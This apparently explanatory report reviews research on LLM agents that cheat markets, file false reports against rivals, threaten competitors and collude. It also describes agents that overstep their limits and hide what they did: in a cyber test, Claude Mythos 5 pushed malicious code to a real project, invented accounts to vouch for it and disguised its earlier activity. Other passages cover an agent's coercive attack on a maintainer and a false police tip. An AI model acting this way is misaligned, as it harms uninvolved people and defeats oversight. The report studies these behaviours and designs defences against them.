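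Each agent in these tests submitted one answer without debate and without seeing the other answers, so the attackers could not persuade honest agents or create a false consensus. MiniRep may be vulnerable to both tactics because it treats agreement as a sign of quality. When most agents support an answer and the verifier doubts it, the system gives the verifier less weight so that one bad verdict cannot override strong agreement. If attackers had already persuaded the honest agents, this rule would protect the wrong answer.

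## Do AI agents exploit reputation systems without being told to?

The cheating agents in Kerr and Cohen's simulated market followed attack plans that the researchers had written. Language-model agents might devise such plans themselves if their operators ask only for profit. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that seller agents often mislead customers without being told to. It is much less certain that they find and target a reputation system's weaknesses.

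### A market where cheating pays

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a simulated marketplace called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller chose what quality of goods to make and what quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts. They learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller. Sellers could also wipe their ratings by re-entering the market.

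The platform fixed the prices, which left lying about quality as the main way to earn more:

| What the seller does | Cost | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

Each seller could spend only $18 a round on production, which widened the profit gap between fake and genuine goods. A seller could make nine fakes for a total profit of $54, or four genuine high-quality goods for a total profit of $16. Faking also carried no risk, because buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale, whatever the seller's rating. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a seller interested only in profit should therefore have faked everything from the first round.

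The sellers fell far short of that. In the runs that measured their intentions, 26.2% of the listed goods were fakes, an average of 131.6 per run. Sellers wiped their ratings 10.6 times per run, or about once each, although they had not lost a single sale to bad ratings. For the comparison with warrants, described below, the paper reports a much lower figure of 45.8 fakes per run in the ratings-only market and does not explain the difference. The ten sellers in that market earned a total of $1,234. They would have made $1,600 by spending their budgets on high-quality goods and selling them honestly, so they were willing to cheat but not good at maximising profit.

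### What the sellers said they would do

In every round, the researchers also asked each seller about the five weaknesses Kerr and Cohen identified. Each question described a situation and offered two answers, one of which exploited the weakness. The agents did not remember the questions, so they could not influence the agents' later moves. Ten sellers over ten rounds gave 100 answers per question in each run. The percentages below are shares of those answers, not of sellers.

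| Weakness | Answers choosing to exploit it | Situation in the question |
|---|---:|---|
| Planned exit | 100% | This is the last round, and your reputation will then disappear |
| Return under a new identity | 63.4% | Your past fraud has brought many bad reviews, which you can clear |
| Early rounds | 43.4% | The market has just opened, and buyers cannot see your history |
| Value imbalance | 23.2% | You could cut prices to build a high reputation quickly |
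| Rating delay | 16.2% | Feedback is late, so you can hide poor quality for a while |

The questions suggested the answers, so an agent that would never have thought of a trick could still pick it from a list of two. Some questions also described false situations. The re-entry question referred to "past fraudulent behavior" even if the seller had always been honest, and sellers in round ten read that the market had just opened. The question on value imbalance was about cutting prices, which no seller could do, and a discount to win customers isn't dishonest in itself.

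The wording of the options may also have lowered some figures. Sellers were least likely to choose the rating-delay option, which described acting dishonestly before "being caught", but they always chose the final-round option, which described a switch to low quality. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the situations also differed. Asking sellers an open-ended question, such as what they planned to do next, would have better tested whether agents find these weaknesses themselves.

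### Backing a claim with money

Lei and colleagues then let sellers offer a warrant, which is a voluntary guarantee backed by escrow. A seller that warrants a claim of high quality puts $8 in escrow and gets it back if the claim is true. A buyer who receives a low-quality product can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. A successful challenge turns the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss.

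If buyers challenge warranted fakes with probability p, a seller earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars per fake. The seller earns $4 from an honest high-quality sale, so honesty is more profitable when p exceeds 1/4. A buyer who believes an item is fake with probability q expects to gain 8q − 1 dollars from a challenge, so challenging is worthwhile when q exceeds 1/8.

The arithmetic holds only if someone can establish an item's true quality. The simulation records it for every item, so its rulings on challenges are always right. A real platform can check whether a parcel contains the advertised phone, but it would struggle to judge whether legal advice was sound. Each mistaken ruling either takes an honest seller's escrow or lets a cheat keep theirs. The warrant also works only if buyers notice fakes and challenge them, since selling warranted fakes is still more profitable than selling honestly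 when fewer than one in four is challenged. Buyers must also prefer warranted goods, because otherwise a cheat can sell without a warrant.

The table shows averages over five runs. In three of the four comparisons, the researchers posted a message about financial pressure in the sellers' chat channel.

| Message to sellers | Fakes sold, ratings only | Fakes sold, with warrants | Buyers' total gain, ratings only | Buyers' total gain, with warrants |
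|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Without a message, warrants were associated with a 69% drop in fakes, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. The published totals show no sign of any challenges. The 14.0 fakes earned their sellers $84.0, or $6 each, so it seems no seller forfeited escrow on a fake. Buyers' gains equal the value of their purchases, with no challenge fees subtracted or winnings added. Unless the totals leave challenges out, sellers became more honest without anyone being punished.

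The threat alone may have deterred the sellers. But Lei and colleagues point out that when everything sells, a rational cheat would sell its fakes without a warrant and keep the full $6. Another possible cause is the sellers' instructions, which in the warrant market explained at length what a misleading claim could cost. The ratings-only instructions had no such passage, and their examples included the profit from passing off low quality as high. The experiment therefore changed the sellers' instructions as well as their potential losses.

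Warrants seemed to work less well under the price-war message than under the other two. The paper's explanation is that a price war squeezes profit margins and so weakens the reward for honesty. However, the platform fixed all prices, so margins stayed the same and only the message differed. Chance could also explain the result, because each condition had only five runs and the gap between 9.8 and 8.0 fakes under the price-war message is much smaller than the variation between runs.

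In the ratings-only column, fakes fell from 45.8 without a message to below 10 with messages about money trouble, which should, if anything, have encouraged cheating. The paper contradicts itself on whether sellers could talk to one another in the runs without a message, so the cause may be the chat rather than the messages. Either way, extra text that had no effect on prices or costs seems to have changed the sellers' conduct more than adding warrants without a message did.

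### Human buyers and unverifiable claims

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested staked claims with 250 human participants over about 5,000 rounds of sales, and report that the stakes limited deception. Lei and colleagues say the sellers in this experiment were language models and the buyers were human. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper on the same idea, also had 250 participants, over 5,208 rounds, but its sellers were bots with fixed scripts. One script had the bot sell honestly for two rounds and then cheat until it made a sale. If both papers describe the same experiment, the experiment is evidence about human buyers, not about what language models do unprompted.

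Those buyers favored warranted products, which sold about 0.31 more units per round. Each additional net positive rating was associated with 0.16 more. But warranted products cost 20% more and buyers had no extra money, so total sales were 11.4% lower than with ratings alone and buyers gained less overall. Some buyers also challenged true claims, hoping to win the escrow. They lost their fees because a program that knew the true quality decided every case. In practice, the design calls for a jury of users to decide, and they could make mistakes.

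Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, looked for a penalty that works when nobody can verify a claim. They had four models write listings for products from real brand catalogues. Despite an instruction to be honest, 63 to 80% of the features that the models added under competitive pressure were false. The platform in this simulation sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowers a seller's reputation by:

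c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, r is the seller's current reputation, and c and λ set the severity. Well-rated sellers are penalised more for each excess complaint because their customers are less suspicious and complain less often. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty without the allowance. The rule fails if misled customers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. Organised false complaints could also push an honest seller's complaint rate above the allowance, and Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work.

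The penalty protected buyers by reducing the liars' sales, but on its own it barely changed what the merchants wrote. They lied less only when a drop in their score triggered a note telling them to reconsider whatever might have hurt their reputation and sales. When the merchants kept that lesson in memory, the false share of what they wrote fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 17 to 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

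### Learned strategy or a response to the prompt?

These results may mean that models have learned to act strategically. Their training text contains many accounts of how sellers cheat, and the goal of making a profit may be enough to make them use that knowledge. The timing in TruthMarketTwin fits this idea, because deceptive themes became more common in the sellers' written reasoning in rounds eight to ten, much as eBay sellers get more negative feedback shortly before they leave the site. Ratings never affected GPT-4o's sales, so it had no financial reason to wait and may have been reproducing a familiar human pattern.

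Agents also exaggerated without being told to in *Toolflation* (2026), where they competed to sell real software tools by rewriting the tools' descriptions. With every seller model, the claims grew beyond what the tools delivered. With one model, the descriptions became so inflated that buyer agents ended up choosing tools by their position in the list.

Alternatively, agents may be responding to how the task is framed. The best evidence is from *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), which studied markets for expert services such as repairs or medical care. Four experts and four customers, all GPT-5.1 agents, met over 16 rounds. Each customer had a big or a small problem, and only the expert knew which. An expert could cheat by giving the cheap treatment, which costs $2 and does not solve a big problem, instead of the full $6 one. The researchers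 changed one sentence about the expert's goal. The table shows how often customers with a big problem got the cheap treatment, next to earlier results from human players.

| Expert | Customers cannot recognise experts | Customers can recognise experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% |
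| GPT-5.1, maximise joint payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% |

With that sentence, experts went from committing fraud nearly always to almost never, while letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with changed the fraud rate by at most 13 points. Recognition had little effect partly because customers chose mainly by price and kept returning to experts who had cheated them, which gave experts little reason to protect their reputations.

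Agents can also follow a stated goal more literally than its author intended. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes a similar market in which experts had to solve the customer's problem but could overcharge for it. Experts told to maximise the joint payoff always overcharged, because an inflated bill moves money from the customer to the expert without changing the total. Only experts told to care about fairness charged honestly.

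When Yang and colleagues showed merchants the note in every round, the merchants became honest even where lying lost them no sales, which suggests that the note's words mattered more than the lost sales. The researchers attribute the merchants' improvement to self-interest because merchants whose reputation never fell kept lying, but those merchants also never saw the note.

On balance, framing explains more of the variation in how much agents cheat, though a profit goal can only lead an agent to cheat if it already knows how. This is a concern for marketplaces because "maximise profit" is an ordinary instruction from an operator, and GPT-5.1 cheated almost as much with no stated goal, although its prompt did tell it to find a strategy for a game. If agents pay little attention to lost sales, a reputation system also does much less to deter them. It can still steer buyers away from known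 cheats if the buyers use it.

A clearer test would keep the instructions identical and vary only whether bad ratings reduce sales. Lei and colleagues plan runs in which buyers can't afford everything, so that bad ratings would reduce sales. They have so far tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the results could change with newer models or with sellers that set their own prices. Such tests could also involve real trades. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' belongings over Slack, and no human approved the deals.

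## How can rule enforcement be turned against those who follow the rules?

If a market lets participants report rule-breakers, a dishonest seller can falsely accuse its honest rivals and get the platform to remove them, rather than having to win customers one at a time by lying about its goods.

In Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation, agents could gain votes by getting rivals removed through false reports. Each round, 64 simulated users vote for at most one post each, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it receives, so 16 agents can average at most four votes. If a false report removed one agent, the maximum average for the rest would rise to about 4.3, and if false reports removed eight, it would double to 8. An agent can recover from a bad rating by doing good work, but removal is permanent and leaves all the votes it would have won later to its rivals.

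The accuser shares this gain with every other survivor, and the gain shrinks as the market grows. With 64 agents, removing one raises the average by less than 2%. But under the simplest enforcement rule, an accuser gives up nothing by filing a report, so even a tiny gain makes a false report worthwhile.

### Three settings and two kinds of bad agent

Besides the marketing contest, Ye and Steinhardt simulated a contest between chatbots and a shared fishery, each for up to 15 rounds. In the chatbot contest, the software pairs agents at random and gives both the same request. Five simulated users vote on the answers, and the winner earns one point. In the fishery, up to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can catch up to 100 fish a round and earns one point per fish. The remaining fish breed, but if a harvest leaves fewer than 100, the fishery collapses and nobody earns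 any more points.

Every agent's instructions include the rules and make all agents responsible for reporting violations. The simplest mechanism removes any reported agent without giving it a chance to reply. The other agents learn who was removed but not who made the accusation. This secrecy protects honest witnesses and liars equally from retaliation.

Half the agents in each run were bad, and the researchers made them in two ways. In the first, they trained an open language model, Qwen3-Next, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. The examples had nothing to do with marketing, fishing or reporting, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The good agents in these runs received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone cannot explain any difference between the good and bad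 agents.

The second way was to write hostile prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethics, but did not mention reports. A stronger one hinted that the enforcement mechanism could eliminate competitors, and the strongest told the agent outright to use reports to eliminate them. The good agents received a friendly prompt.

### False reports nobody asked for

Nobody told the trained agents to misuse reports, but in the marketing and chatbot settings, false accusations made up a much larger share of their reports than of the good agents' reports. Some stated their motives in their written reasoning. One marketing agent reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition", and another reported an agent because its post about a speaker might be drawing customers away.

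The table shows how well the remove-on-report rule separated agents that broke a norm from agents that never did. Removing agents at random would give a value of 1. Values above 1 mean that the rule removed offenders faster than innocent agents, and values below 1 mean the reverse.

| How the researchers made the bad agents | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training on unrelated harmful data | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
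| Prompt to win at all costs | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Prompt hinting at misuse of reports | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Prompt demanding misuse of reports | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

With trained bad agents, the rule removed good marketers and chatbots nearly as fast as bad ones. In these two settings, prompting agents to win at all costs only modestly raised the number of false reports. Prompted agents approached the trained agents' level of false reporting only when the prompt hinted at abuse, and the rule was then hardly better than chance.

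The chatbot result is slightly weaker evidence of unprompted abuse than the marketing result. In pilot runs the chatbots rarely thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt added a line asking every agent to consider how to improve its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent had broken a rule. Mentioning both together may have suggested reporting opponents as a way to move up. But good agents received the same line, and a smaller share of their reports were false.

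Agents built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, behaved much the same way. More training on harmful data also led to more false reports. The number of competitors made no clear difference, although removing one rival is worth less in a crowded market. Ye and Steinhardt leave open whether the agents reported rivals whenever doing so offered any advantage or were not sophisticated enough to adjust to the competition.

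### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, the trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, and incentives probably explain why. The lake replaces at most 225 fish a round, when 1,500 remain. Twenty agents could share that growth by taking about 11 fish each. If each takes 100 instead, the first harvest removes 2,000 fish, the stock recovers only to 1,200, and the second harvest empties the lake.

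A selfish agent therefore gains far more by removing a rival that takes 100 fish than one that takes 11. The rival that takes 100 is also the one breaking the rule on sustainable fishing, so the most profitable report is an accurate one. In marketing, a false report can be just as profitable, because an honest rival's votes are worth as much as a dishonest rival's.

In the chatbot contest, a false report helps the reporter when it removes a strong opponent, who may well be one following the rules. Removing a weak opponent makes the reporter's next match harder on average, because each surviving chatbot still plays about one match per round. Ye and Steinhardt are therefore only partly right to argue that a false report against any competitor helps the reporter in this contest too.

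Agents in the fishery could also see one another's catches, which made accurate reports easy to write. Even so, agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt accused others indiscriminately, and so few agents remained that the fishery ended within three rounds. Ye and Steinhardt take the contrast between these agents and the trained ones as evidence that the trained agents adapted their reports to their interests. But the comparison is imperfect because the prompted agents ran on the "Think" version of Qwen3-Next, which reasons at length before answering, while the trained agents ran on the ordinary "Instruct" version.

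If incentives explain the difference, peer reporting suits communities where breaking a rule directly harms other members, such as agents sharing a limited computing budget. It is much riskier among sellers competing for the same customers.

### Threats, recruited accusers and provocation

An accuser may profit just by threatening to file a false report. Suppose an honest agent expects to earn $1,000 from future work, and a false report would have a 30% chance of getting it banned. The report would have an expected cost of $300, so paying $100 to prevent it looks sensible. Successful, honest agents are attractive targets because they have the most future income to lose. If the victim pays, the accuser files no report, so a platform that measures abuse by counting false reports will miss the extortion.

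Threats of bad ratings work the same way. On Base, the ten zero ratings that cut an agent's average from 90 to 60 in the earlier example would cost less than three cents. A victim who pays cannot be sure the threats will stop, because the extortionist can return from another wallet. The threat of a false report in retaliation can also silence a witness to a real breach.

Ye and Steinhardt found rare examples of such behaviour among the trained bad agents. Some marketing agents threatened competitors or asked other agents to report a third party. In the fishery, some threatened to report others as leverage or proposed secret agreements to overfish. Some chatbots sent opponents misleading advice to draw out a weak or rule-breaking answer. One urged its opponent to tell a user that the United States should admit no more immigrants.

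Provocation of this kind is hard to police. An opponent that followed bad advice could commit a real breach, and a report of it would be accurate. A judge that looked only at the accused agent's public answer would uphold the report without seeing the private message that led to the breach.

To stop a lone liar, a platform might act only when several participants report the same agent, but an attacker can get around this rule by recruiting other accusers or using many accounts. In a population of 16 agents, half of them bad, the eight bad agents could easily satisfy a rule requiring five accusers. Raising the threshold makes false accusations harder to organise, but it also protects real offenders whose conduct only one or two honest agents have seen.

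### Mistaken judges and vague rules

Ye and Steinhardt's stronger mechanisms have a language model check reports before removing an agent. The model is very small (Qwen3-0.6B) because a large one would cost too much on a busy platform. Its input is the rules, the accused agent's last three rounds of activity and the accuser's stated reason. An accuser could therefore try to manipulate the model by putting a misleading argument or a prompt injection in the stated reason. The simulations did not include attackers who deliberately targeted the model.

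An accuser can also exploit a judge's ordinary mistakes. If a judge wrongly upholds 5% of false reports, and its mistakes are independent, 20 reports against the same innocent agent have a 64% chance of producing at least one wrongful ban. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that clears a post once will probably clear it again. But agents keep producing new posts and answers, so an accuser can keep trying unless failed reports carry a penalty.

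Even larger judges disagree about which agents broke the rules. GPT-5-mini, which labelled violations for the experiments, flagged 17 of the 555 marketing agents (3%) and 60 of the 339 chatbots (18%) that the study's more expensive judge cleared. It also missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators in each setting, so some reports that the study counts as false were probably accurate.

Vague rules may explain part of this disagreement. GPT-5-mini judged the agents by the same short rules the agents had received, while the expensive judge had several pages of hand-refined guidance. Under that guidance, an advertisement claiming that a charger "works with every device ever made" is deceptive, but "best on the market" is normal exaggeration. An advertisement may ask whether viewers are tired of their acne, but it may not call them ugly. An accuser who has only the short rule can report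 all of these advertisements and sound sincere.

Other rules are even more open to interpretation. The chatbots must be useful and accurate, so a rival can present almost any mediocre answer as a violation. The fishing rules require agents to favour conservation when the effects are uncertain, but they don't set a catch limit. One agent could therefore call a catch of 15 fish cautious while another calls it reckless. A fixed quota would settle the dispute, but agents could then take the full quota even when the stock was falling.

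### Fake witnesses against a software maintainer

Human maintainers enforce the rules of open-source software projects by deciding which proposed changes to accept. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get past a maintainer by inventing people who supported it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small test network. AISI had left internet access on and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) explains that the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. After other attempts failed, the model noticed that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project that it believed the machine downloaded software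 from. The project's developers had no connection to the test.

Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), an outside developer then used an isolated environment to run other code the model had uploaded, and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. In response, Mythos 5 created another account and used it to vouch for the change by email and in the public discussion. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

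The outside developer had in effect filed an honest report, and the model responded with a false witness. The same technique could support a false accusation, since a maintainer who hears from two accounts can't easily tell whether they belong to two people. The accounts could also outlast the agent that made them. AISI found that one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and that agents in later runs found and used what it had left.

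AISI attributes the behaviour to the model's persistence in pursuing the task and reports that nobody told it to deceive anyone. But people set the goal, provided the internet access, and did not tell the model to avoid manipulating people. The faulty instructions only partly explain the behaviour, because the model sometimes went beyond the test even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43.

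Mythos 5 referred to the maintainers as "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the run with a simulated internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, the model still attacked in every sample, although it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

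Anthropic's own replays, which Bot Mutiny summarises, suggest that warnings work better early on. Replayed from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% after the researchers edited its reasoning to note possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real. The AISI replays began as the model was about to submit the malicious code, which may be why their edits had so little effect.

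The model therefore seems to have acted to finish the task, with mistaken beliefs about the maintainers playing at most a partial role. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because the model's clearly invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that its target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants.

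Other models have behaved similarly in simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model also created fake identities and made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Newer Anthropic models began the Mythos attack in 0 to 13% of replays, but they also mentioned more often that they might be under evaluation, so their restraint might not carry over to situations they believe are real.

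### A public attack and a false police tip

In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer. In a summer 2026 post on misaligned agents, Anthropic describes the attack as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing the decision.

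This is extortion that targets a person's public reputation instead of their score in a reputation system. A maintainer who expects such an attack may accept poor code or stop reviewing agents' work, and either response weakens the project's rules for everyone else.

It is less certain how much a human directed the agent. Anthropic calls it autonomous, but OpenClaw agents work under instructions from their operators, and readers cannot tell from a published post whether the operator requested it, approved it or knew nothing about it. Simula's researchers report that some of the most manipulative agents on Moltbook were following human instructions. The case is good evidence that agents can put this kind of pressure on people, but weaker evidence that they choose to do so on their own.

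Agents can also misuse official reporting channels. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic classified the tip as an unintended action, which implies that nobody had asked the model to deceive the police. The model's motive is unclear, and it had no obvious rival to harm or reward to gain from an accusation. A false tip can still waste investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Penalties for false reports might not deter an agent with nothing at stake, especially if its operator does not learn of the report for two months.

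## How can an enforcement system discourage false reports?

Under a rule that removes any agent who is reported, a liar risks nothing by accusing a rival. Ye and Steinhardt designed four replacement rules, each meant to fix a fault in the one before. They tested all four in their marketing, chatbot and fishery simulations, with the same trained and prompted bad agents.

### Checking reports and punishing failed ones

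Under Checked, a small language model examines every report and removes the accused agent only if it finds a clear violation. This stops many false accusations, but the platform pays for a check on every report, and a liar whose report fails can file another in the next round.

Backfire adds a penalty by removing any agent whose report the model rejects. This rule quickly removes frequent liars, but it punishes one honest mistake as severely as repeated lying, and it also punishes honest agents for the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly rejects 10% of accurate reports, a good agent that files one accurate report per round has a 21% chance of surviving 15 rounds (0.9¹⁵). An agent that never reports avoids this penalty, so honest witnesses have a reason to keep quiet.

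Judges can be much less accurate than that. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could spot violations of ten household rules in 80 computer-generated stories about a family. The model agreed with the majority of human annotators 86% of the time, but it missed 51% of the violations they found. Newer models are better judges, but the one that checks reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations is very small.

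### Weighting reports by the reporter's record

RepVote gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of its reports that the model has upheld, and f is the number it has rejected. This is the Beta score with a higher starting value. A newcomer counts as having filed two valid reports and one false one, which gives it a reputation of 2/3.

When one agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion total for the accused. The model runs a check only when this total reaches 2/3. The total then returns to zero, and everyone who contributed to it gains or loses reputation. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, and so are two reports from agents with reputations of 0.4 and 0.3. Habitual liars gradually lose the ability to trigger checks, which saves money and gives them fewer chances to benefit from the model's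 mistakes.

RepVote's weakness is that true reports cancel out false ones. An agent that lies in a quarter of its reports settles at a reputation of 0.75, which lets it trigger checks on its own indefinitely. It can earn credit by reporting real offenders, then use that credit to make false reports against honest competitors. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering.

A heavier fixed penalty, which counts each false report three times, makes laundering more expensive. But an agent can still stay above 2/3 if fewer than one in seven of its reports are false. EscRepVote therefore raises the penalty each time. The first false report counts as 3, the next as 6, the one after that as 9, and so on, so the formula becomes:

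(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2)

The table compares the three rules for an agent with 10 valid and 10 false reports, and shows how many lies each rule tolerates.

| Rule | Reputation after 10 valid and 10 false reports | Valid reports needed to offset 10 false ones | Most false reports in 300 without ending below 2/3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RepVote | 12/23 = 0.52 | 20 | 100 |
| Fixed penalty of 3 | 12/43 = 0.28 | 60 | 42 |
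| EscRepVote | 12/178 = 0.07 | 330 | 9 |

Triggering a check takes two reporters with a reputation of 0.52 each, or ten with a reputation of 0.07 each. Under EscRepVote, a reporter cannot mix true and false reports in any fixed ratio indefinitely, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, while the credit grows in proportion to the number of valid ones.

### How well the four designs worked

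To compare the designs, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of offenders removed against the share of innocent agents removed as each run progressed. They then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would produce over the same range, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. If a system steadily removes 60% of offenders while removing 20% of innocent agents, the two areas are 0.06 and 0.02, and its score is 3.

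| Setting and bad agents | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marketing, trained | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, win at all costs | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint at misuse | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, demand for misuse | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, trained | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, win at all costs | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
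| Chatbots, hint at misuse | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, demand for misuse | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, trained | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, win at all costs | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint at misuse | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, demand for misuse | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions. Backfire came first in five, and in all five the prompt hinted at or demanded false reports. Bad agents lied so often in those conditions that removing liars efficiently removed offenders. But with trained chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, the worst result of any design, because it removed innocent agents faster than offenders.

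EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report. It only reduces the weight of that agent's later reports, and offenders are removed when somebody else reports them. When marketers were told to win at all costs, Backfire and EscRepVote removed about the same share of offenders by the end, but Backfire removed roughly twice the share of innocent agents. EscRepVote used less computing on checks than Checked did in eight conditions, but 71% more in one.

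Small differences between scores in the table mean little. In a separate test with four runs per condition, Ye and Steinhardt varied the EscRepVote penalty. For chatbots told to win at all costs, the scores were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 at penalty factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7. They attribute such jumps to random variation between runs. The main table averages eight runs, which reduces but does not eliminate this noise. EscRepVote's consistency across conditions is therefore better evidence in its favor than its lead in any one condition.

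The scores also don't measure how many offenders remain. A design that removes only 10% of innocent agents can score up to 20, while one that removes 80% can score at most 2.5, so a very cautious system could score well and still fail to remove most offenders.

The gains probably came from ignoring liars rather than deterring them. The results do not show that agents learned to stop lying. The agents received no direct feedback on whose reports had failed, and their regular updates did not include their own reputations.

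### Honest mistakes, new accounts and a deceived judge

Escalation also lowers the reputation of honest reporters. Suppose the judge model upholds 90% of an honest agent's reports. Under EscRepVote, the agent's reputation is 0.73 after 9 upheld reports and 1 rejected one. It falls to 0.60 after 27 and 3, and to 0.36 after 90 and 10, when RepVote would still give it 0.89. If the judge missed half of all violations, an agent that reported only real ones would end up with 0.07, the same as the agent that lied half the time. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so they could not show much of this decline.

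An agent with a low reputation can still report, but it needs others to back it up. This requirement matters most when only one agent saw the violation. Recovery is slow because an agent earns credit only when a check takes place, and its reports alone no longer trigger one. A newcomer whose only report fails drops to a reputation of 1/3 and needs six valid reports to return to 2/3.

The model can answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a 1 makes a report valid, so an "uncertain" verdict of 0.5 apparently counts against the reporter as much as a clear rejection. One possible fix is to leave uncertain verdicts off the reporter's record. The system could also let old mistakes expire, but a liar could then wait for a clean record before lying again.

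*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent that seems broken would be quarantined, which reduces its influence for a limited time but does not count its errors as offences. Random errors suggest a fault, while errors that follow a pattern suggest intent. Johnson has not tested quarantine, and a lying agent might add random errors to pass as broken.

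Whitewashing, or returning under a new name to escape a bad reputation, would weaken all of these designs. A liar whose reputation has dropped to 0.07 can come back with a reputation of 2/3, which is enough for its report alone to trigger a check. Lowering the starting value would prevent this, but honest newcomers would then need others to support their reports. An attacker with many accounts could also have some of them break the rules openly and report them from another, earning credit for accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt's populations were fixed, so neither tactic was possible.

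The designs also depend on the judge recognizing false reports. If an accuser deceives the judge, the system records the false report as valid and the accuser's reputation rises. EscRepVote would then give more weight to accusers who lie successfully. The simulations did not test this case, or an agent that behaves well for months and then lies once for a large gain.

### Graded penalties and precise rules

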